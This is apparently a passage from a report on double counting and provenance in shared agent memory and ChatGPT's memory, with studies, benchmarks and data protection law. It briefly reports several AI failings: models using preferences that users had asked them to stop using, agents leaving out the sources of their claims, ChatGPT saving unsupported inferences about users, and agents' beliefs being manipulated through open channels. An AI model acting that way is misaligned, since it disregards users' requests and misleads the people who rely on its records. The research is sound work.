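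*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule can be correct for both copied and independent reports if it uses only the reports and their reliability. When two matching reports are each right 80% of the time, the probability that they are right is 0.80 if one copies the other and 0.94 if they are independent. A rule that gives the same answer in both cases must be off by at least 0.07 in one of them.

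Bara also had a small language model read invented memos and estimate a company's revenue. He combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, that fell to 26%. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, it was 93%, so the shared memo caused the drop, not the number of estimates.

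Similar wording is a poor sign that reports were copied. In another of Bara's tests, a program grouped reports by similarity. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by 0.04.

### Copies and second looks

Counting every source once seems like an easy solution, but it can discard good evidence. If two agents read the same personnel file, the second may catch the first one's misreading, though neither can catch an error in the file. In Bara's model, m reports from one source are worth

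m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variance in a report's error that comes from the source. For exact copies ρ is 1, and any number of them count as one report. In the revenue test ρ was about 0.33, which would make 32 readings of a memo worth nearly three independent reports. Even that is too generous, because copies of one model tend to misread a memo in the same way. With Bara's estimate of those shared mistakes, the 32 readings are worth about 1.2.

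Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested the effect of telling models to count each source once. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and gave enough information to calculate the correct probability. When the errors in a source's reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it did better when the reports were copies. A useful record therefore shows how each agent got its information as well as where the claim began. For example, the payroll agent might have copied an entry, asked Dana again or opened the personnel file itself.

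### Rumours in sensor networks

Engineers who combine data from networks of sensors have long called this problem rumour propagation or data incest. In *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, Noack, Sijs and colleagues describe a sensor A that sends its reading to B and C. To save transmissions, B and C each merge it with their own readings and forward only the result. D receives both results and counts A's reading twice.

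A source can even confirm its own report. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives the example of a diner who rates a restaurant poorly online, which influences a second diner to do the same. The first diner then sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation and posts another poor rating.

There are three main remedies:

- **Send the original data to one place.** Labels on the readings prevent double counting, but the network has to carry much more traffic.
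- **Divide out what the estimates share.** Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, give the general formula. For two agents that each got odds of 4 to 1 from Dana's report, it gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4. Adding the third agent leaves the odds at 4. The method requires a history of what went into each estimate.
- **Allow for any amount of overlap.** Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the estimates instead of adding up their evidence. A similar average of the agents' odds would also give 4 to 1, but it would give the same answer for two independent reports, where 16 to 1 is correct.

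Dividing out shared data can fail even when the history is known. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) describes a network in which one node must subtract two earlier estimates that reached it through other nodes. Without a direct link to one of the two, it can't remove the double counting exactly. The database agent would have the same difficulty if Carl and Mira both sent it summaries that drew on Dana's remark, and it never saw the remark itself.

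Noack and colleagues warn that full bookkeeping often takes more resources than sensor networks have. Agents with a shared memory can do it more easily because they already use one central store.

### Deciding what a team may read

A team can also check each claim before other agents see it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, compared rules for making this decision. Each rule chooses one of four actions:

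- **Promote** puts the claim in the shared memory.
- **Request evidence** postpones the decision until there is better support.
- **Keep private** leaves the claim out of the shared memory.
- **Abstain** makes no judgment, for instance because the sources contradict each other.

In the main test, six agents work for six rounds with documents about invented events. In one scenario, two agents read that a county board has a new head, but one document names Petra Kyle and the other Maro Dain. Two rounds later, an official record names Kyle. At the end, a model answers a question using only the shared memory. Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios, so they know which claims are true and which documents copy others. They ran 100 versions with each of four models. The table shows the percentages of false and true claims that each of four rules promoted with two of those models.

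| Rule for promoting a claim | Qwen3.5-9B, false | Qwen3.5-9B, true | Claude Opus 5, false | Claude Opus 5, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source supports it and none contradicts it | 100 | 96 | 67 | 53 |
| A language model approves it | 100 | 100 | 47 | 44 |
| Two sources that don't look like copies support it | 31 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| An authoritative type of source supports it | 16 | 48 | 12 | 35 |

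The judge was the same model as the agents. Qwen promoted every claim. Claude rejected more than half the false claims but also more than half the true ones, so it was stricter without being better at telling true claims from false ones. In a separate test with 400 fixed cases, four judges chose the correct action only 41% to 48% of the time, and none abstained in any of the high-stakes cases that called for it. Simple statistical models trained on similar cases got about 65% right.

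The rule that required two sources promoted no claims, true or false, in the 60 basic scenarios. It detected copies only when the wording was nearly identical. When one agent received a false claim and an exact copy of it, the final answer never repeated the claim, but it did in about two-thirds of cases when the copy was reworded. The rule based on source type resisted both kinds of copy until Li and colleagues labelled the reworded one as an official document, after which the final answer repeated the false claim 70% of the time.

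In another test, the two-source rule had the true list of which documents were copies. It rejected every copy but still promoted 95% of false claims that had independent support. Records of origin prevent double counting, but two independent sources can both be wrong.

When the memory held a false entry with no true one alongside it, the final model repeated the false entry in 97% to 99% of cases. With one true entry alongside, the models gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases. The high rate is weak evidence that the models are gullible, because their instructions called the entries "vetted beliefs" and told them to use nothing else. But it does show how much the final answer depends on which entries are admitted to memory.

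The agents were also unreliable at recording where their claims came from. They were supposed to list any shared entry that a claim relied on, but Qwen's agents listed none for their 78 claims in the basic scenarios. It is safer for the program to log which entries it put in each agent's prompt.

One result suggests that repetition does less harm than the 64 to 1 example implies. In a setup that admitted every claim to the shared memory, Li and colleagues stopped the agents from reading it. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, so most of their claims had come after reading what others wrote. But false entries fell only from 28 to 27, because nearly all the errors came from the documents. The test doesn't show what happens under a rule that counts supporters, where repeated claims could do more damage.

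None of the rules could retract an entry, so all 1,695 false ones stayed in the memory.

### Checking shared entries when an agent returns

Even a true entry can become outdated while an agent is away. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a travel plan and then leaves the team for a while. While it is gone, the other agents change the hotel and the railway changes the train time. The plan was correct when the agent saved it, but parts of it are now unsafe to use.

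Their system, TRACE, decides what the returning agent may rely on:

1. It compares the agent's saved entries with the record of what has changed since.
2. It removes entries that have expired or that a later entry explicitly replaces.
3. It looks for less obvious conflicts, such as a train recommendation for a trip whose destination has changed. A second check confirms that the later event really undermines the entry.
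4. It keeps an entry only if the agent has permission to use it, it is still current, it applies to the task and it has a link to its source.
5. It selects a short set of entries that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If it can't cover them, it starts the agent with an empty memory or blocks its return.

TRACE records a reason for each rejection, and a team can keep rejected entries for auditors.

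Restoring everything brings back outdated entries, while starting afresh loses valid ones. In a test that mixed valid and invalid information, TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected at least 98% of the invalid. On changes that nobody stated outright, one model's accuracy was 52% with TRACE and 30% with the next best method, but TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. CUPMem, which infers such changes when it writes to memory, scored 81% on a smaller set where TRACE scored 59%, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when updates explicitly replaced old entries, and its accuracy fell with longer absences.

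A memory that contains only "Alice is an admin" would fail the fourth step because it has no link to a source, but a record of Dana's mistaken remark could pass.

### The case for admitting beliefs

If a team passes on every report with its full history, each agent has to read and weigh the same reports before it acts, and two agents may reach different conclusions. A vetting step can weigh the reports once, perhaps after checking the staff directory, and give every agent the same short answer.

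Li and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When every claim was admitted, the final model gave false answers in 32% to 47% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 9% under the source-type rule. The rule also reduced correct answers by 2 to 19 percentage points. That seems a good trade when access to a customer database is at stake, though many of the scenarios supplied the official documents that the rule relies on.

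Vetting can still take a lot of human work. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tested a cautious rule on 120 proposed entries from their own projects. The rule sent 69% of the proposals to a person. Only 3% of the entries it promoted were unsafe, compared with 37% for a rule that checked only the sources and scope. Sending a person every proposal without clearly independent support was about as safe and required review of only 49%. People can also find these decisions hard. Two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of 133 proposals from other coding agents, and after settling their differences, they considered none safe to promote automatically.

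Somebody may therefore need to review a decision later, and the verdict alone isn't enough for that. Qi and colleagues' reviewers used a form that covers most of what the vetting step should keep:

- the claim, with links to the original evidence
- whether the supporting reports are independent or share a source, prompt or tool
- any evidence against the claim
- the conditions under which it holds
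- the decision and the reason for it

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) also recommends recording which connections an agent added itself, because other agents may repeat an inference as if somebody had verified it. In the study's shared-feed experiment, a judge that could read the original material failed to catch more than half the rumours.

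The team also needs a log of who read each entry. When Dana corrects herself on 20 May, removing "Alice is an admin" doesn't correct what other agents have already written based on it. The log identifies those agents, so the team can recheck what they wrote after reading it. The verdict needs a label marking it as a conclusion, or the next vetting step may count it as a fourth report about Alice.

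## ChatGPT's memory: records about a person

ChatGPT's memory is mostly about its user, and most of it came from that user. Failing to record who said something therefore matters less than it would in a memory shared by a whole team. If an entry reads "User is learning Python", ChatGPT almost certainly got this from the user, who is the best person to ask about it. But people also tell ChatGPT about their health, families and colleagues. They can be wrong about all of these, and the colleagues have legal rights over what a company records about them.

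### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024 ChatGPT began to keep saved memories, short notes that it writes during a conversation. A year later OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats and works out what may be useful. A stronger version followed in early June 2026, first for paying users in the US, as Gangwar reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026). OpenAI built this version to work without the saved memories, which earlier dreaming had only supplemented.

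A saved memory is close to a belief entry. Dreaming produces something more like a derived belief, because ChatGPT infers it from stored chats and can revise it. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This fixes a fault in the old memory, which could lead ChatGPT to keep recommending Singapore restaurants to a user back in California. But the date passing doesn't prove that the user went. If the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the new entry is false, while a record such as "In May the user was planning a July trip to Singapore" is still true.

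Users can see some of where a remembered item came from. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A list called Sources may appear under a reply, and the user can often open the chat, file or email that contributed to the reply. The list may leave out some of what shaped the reply. Users can also read and correct the main points of the memory on a summary page, but it too may omit details. A user can trace many replies to a chat, but can't count on finding the sentence behind every remembered item.

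Connected apps also bring in statements from people other than the user. If Sam's inbox contains an email from a client complaining about Tom, the source of the complaint is the client, not Sam.

### What 2,050 saved memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied users' saved ChatGPT memories. The researchers recruited 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who used their legal right of access to get their ChatGPT data and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

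ChatGPT wrote 96% of the entries without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues measured this by searching the user's message for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed misspelled requests. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT data, accepts approximate matches for this reason. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* supports this finding with a larger sample. It found signs of a request in only 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users.

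Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it labelled 52% as containing psychological information. Nearly three-quarters of those entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others were more intimate, such as one noting that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

The study's best-known figure is that 84% of the memories are grounded in what users said. This is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's earlier messages or memories. In a long history, many words will turn up by chance, and the figure fell to 47% when the comparison used only the message that triggered the entry.

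Dash and colleagues got a better measure by asking GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the user's history:

| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| The user said it, or the entry paraphrases what the user said | 77% |
| It follows logically from what the user said | 14% |
| The support is weak | 5% |
| There is no support, or the history contradicts it | 4% |

The last two rows come to about 185 entries. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a fair guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else's party. Not all the unsupported entries are mistakes, since some probably came from files users had uploaded, which GPT-4o didn't have access to when it judged the entries.

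The 77% may also be too high, because the history included earlier memories. If ChatGPT guessed that someone liked Nirvana and later wrote another entry based on that guess, the first entry could count as support for the second. Even an entry that faithfully records what a user said will be wrong if the user was wrong. Both studies cover saved memories, so neither measures how well dreaming represents what people said.

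### Where the user has the last word

Whether an entry needs a record of who said it depends largely on its subject:

| Subject | Example | How good a witness the user is |
|---|---|---|
| Own preferences | Prefers short answers | Usually the best there is |
| Own experience | Marijuana helps them slow down | Best on how it feels, less good on what causes it |
| Own health | Is allergic to penicillin | Knows the symptoms, may have the wrong diagnosis |
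| Other people | Tom is unreliable | One observer among several |
| The wider world | The office closes at six | Depends on how they know |

If a user says she prefers short answers, ChatGPT has no better source to check. It can store the preference as a plain claim with little loss, provided it also keeps the date and any limits, such as "for work emails". People can misjudge their own tastes, but they would usually find an assistant that overruled them more annoying than one that was occasionally wrong.

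This authority covers only what the user has said. She never told ChatGPT that she liked Nirvana, so that entry has no more authority than any other guess. Labeling each entry "stated" or "inferred" would preserve this difference without keeping her whole message.

Memories about health are harder to handle. One memory in Garimella's data recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. If ChatGPT had shortened this to "User has antisocial personality disorder", later replies could have treated a worry as a diagnosis. ChatGPT kept a similar distinction in the table's marijuana entry by writing that the user "finds that" it helps. Many of these entries already begin with "User", so ChatGPT can attribute a claim to the user just by adding a verb such as "believes".

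### Corrections, changes of mind and requests to stop

Even when users have the last word, the memory has to work out what they mean by it. Suppose it contains "User likes spicy food", and the user then objects in one of three ways:

- **"That was my brother, not me."** This is a correction, and the entry was never true.
- **"I've gone off spicy food."** The preference has changed, so the entry was true until recently.
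- **"Stop bringing up spicy food."** The entry may still be true, but the user doesn't want ChatGPT to use it.

A memory that deletes the entry treats all three alike. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by giving every record four fields, for the claim, its evidence, the situations in which it applies and its status. The status can be active, superseded or retracted, where "retracted" means the user has asked the assistant to stop using the claim. Lu and colleagues call these records belief memory, but the evidence field cites messages, and the system regenerates the records from the raw history whenever the history or the request changes. The records are therefore closer to derived beliefs than to bare ones.

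They tested the status field on ten topics with two agents, one running on a Qwen model and the other on DeepSeek. When a preference had changed, each agent answered correctly on nine topics. When the user had asked the assistant to stop using a preference, the record included that request every time, yet the Qwen agent followed it on only one topic and the DeepSeek agent on two. Ten topics is a small sample, but the gap is very large. The models mostly used a claim even when they had also read a note telling them not to, much as several models ignored the "unverified" tags in Kwon's tests. A program could avoid this by leaving retracted claims out of the prompt.

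Lu and colleagues give a reason for keeping retracted preferences in memory. In one benchmark question, a user had asked the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture, and later asked for buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four answers mentioned the forgotten preference. The agent picked the fourth because its memory listed the preference as retracted. The record helped partly because the question was multiple choice, since an agent writing its own answer with no record of the preference would have no reason to mention it. But a process that keeps rereading old chats could find the preference again, and the agent would then need a record of the user's request to avoid bringing it up.

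ChatGPT has a button labelled "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says that it makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the source. The button therefore suits someone who is tired of a topic, but not someone who wants ChatGPT to forget it, which requires deletion.

### What the law counts as accurate

A memory about an identifiable person is personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects. The UK has its own version with the same article numbers. Three articles bear on what a memory may say:

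- **Article 5(1)(d)** requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
- **Article 16** lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement.
- **Article 17** lets people have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose.

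The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that a record of an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees or because the opinion later proves wrong. But the record must make clear that it gives an opinion and, where this matters, whose opinion it is.

Suppose Sam tells ChatGPT, "Tom is unreliable. He missed two deadlines in April." If the memory stores "Tom is unreliable", it presents Sam's opinion as a fact about Tom and leaves out whose opinion it was. If it stores "On 3 May Sam called Tom unreliable", the record is accurate as long as Sam said it. Tom could add his side, but he would find it hard to have the record changed, as *Your right to get your data corrected*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, explains. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which applies the EU version of the law, says that an organisation has no obligation to change a third party's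 opinion. *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records*, from the law firm Nelsons, describes a case in which a judge held that the ICO can require a hospital to correct a wrong date of birth but not a medical opinion.

The missed deadlines are different because Tom either missed them or didn't, and the company has duties beyond attributing the claim to Sam. When somebody else supplies information, the ICO expects an organisation to record the information and its source accurately, take reasonable steps to check the information, and consider any challenge to it. The checks should be more thorough when the consequences are greater, so an agent that helps decide who gets promoted should check the April deadlines first. If the information is wrong, UK law allows the regulator to order steps to address it, even when the organisation accurately recorded what a third party said.

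The law also has a rough equivalent of a justification. If Sam's opinion turns out to rest on a false claim about the deadlines, the ICO says the organisation should note this in the record. When the ICO orders an organisation to correct a wrong fact, it can also require the organisation to correct or erase opinions that appear to rest on that fact. An organisation can find those opinions much more easily if it has stored what they rest on.

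A mistake does not always have to be deleted, either. A hospital may keep a misdiagnosis on file because it explains the treatment a patient received, as long as the record makes the mistake clear. By the same reasoning, an agent could keep Dana's remark about Alice after 20 May if it marked the remark as withdrawn. Police have more latitude under ICO guidance on law enforcement, which allows them to keep accurate records of allegations that proved unfounded. Under the same guidance, when police must preserve data as evidence, they should restrict its use instead of altering it.

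(According to ICO's *A guide to the data protection principles*, this guidance is under review because of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, so some of it may change.)

### The privacy cost of keeping the source

Attribution makes a record more accurate, but also more revealing. Data protection law has separate principles of data minimisation (holding no more data than the purpose requires) and storage limitation (holding it no longer than necessary). "User is vegetarian" is enough information for suggesting a restaurant. The original message might read, "I stopped eating meat after my heart scare, and my husband is furious." Storing that message would also keep details about her heart and her marriage.

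Testimony records also identify more people. Storing "Sam called Tom unreliable" instead of "Tom is unreliable" adds information about Sam. If Tom asked to see the record, showing it to him would reveal what Sam had said in private. Garimella found that 5.8% of memories, belonging to more than a quarter of the users, contained identifying information about somebody else, including children's names and ages and the behaviour of former partners. These people usually can't know the entries exist, so in practice they can't ask to have them corrected or deleted.

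Short belief entries can also do harm. Garimella points out that a memory file is a more convenient profile than years of chats, because ChatGPT has already picked out what seems important. GPT-5 judged that 83% of 577 users with at least three memories were at medium risk of being identified from their combined entries. Garimella did the labelling in a few hours and warns that it may contain errors. Still, a fact is just as personal when it is stored without the sentence it came from, and leaving out who said it can make the entry less fair.

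### What happens when the user deletes the chat

Suppose ChatGPT saves Sam's complaint about Tom as a memory, and Sam later regrets complaining and deletes the chat. OpenAI says the saved memory stays, because ChatGPT stores it separately from the chat. This is bad for both privacy and accuracy, since the claim about Tom can still affect later replies, but Sam can no longer look up what he said or why.

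Deleting only the saved memory doesn't remove the complaint either, because the chat remains and ChatGPT may use it if Sam lets it refer to past conversations. To remove the complaint completely, Sam has to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The changes can take time to reach every part of the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Switching memory off doesn't replace these steps, because ChatGPT may form new memories from the remaining chats if Sam switches it on again.

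Every extra copy of a remark is one more thing to delete, which is a reason not to keep testimony records. But some of the difficulty arises because saved memories don't link to the chats they came from. If they did, ChatGPT could offer to delete a memory and its chat together, or follow Zep's rule and remove a fact once no remaining source supports it. The link would need only the chat's identifier, so it would reveal much less than a stored quotation.

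A memory could also store more detail for some subjects than for others. For a preference, the claim, its date and a link are probably enough. A claim about somebody else needs the speaker's name and perhaps an expiry date. It may be best not to save Sam's complaint unless he asks ChatGPT to remember it.
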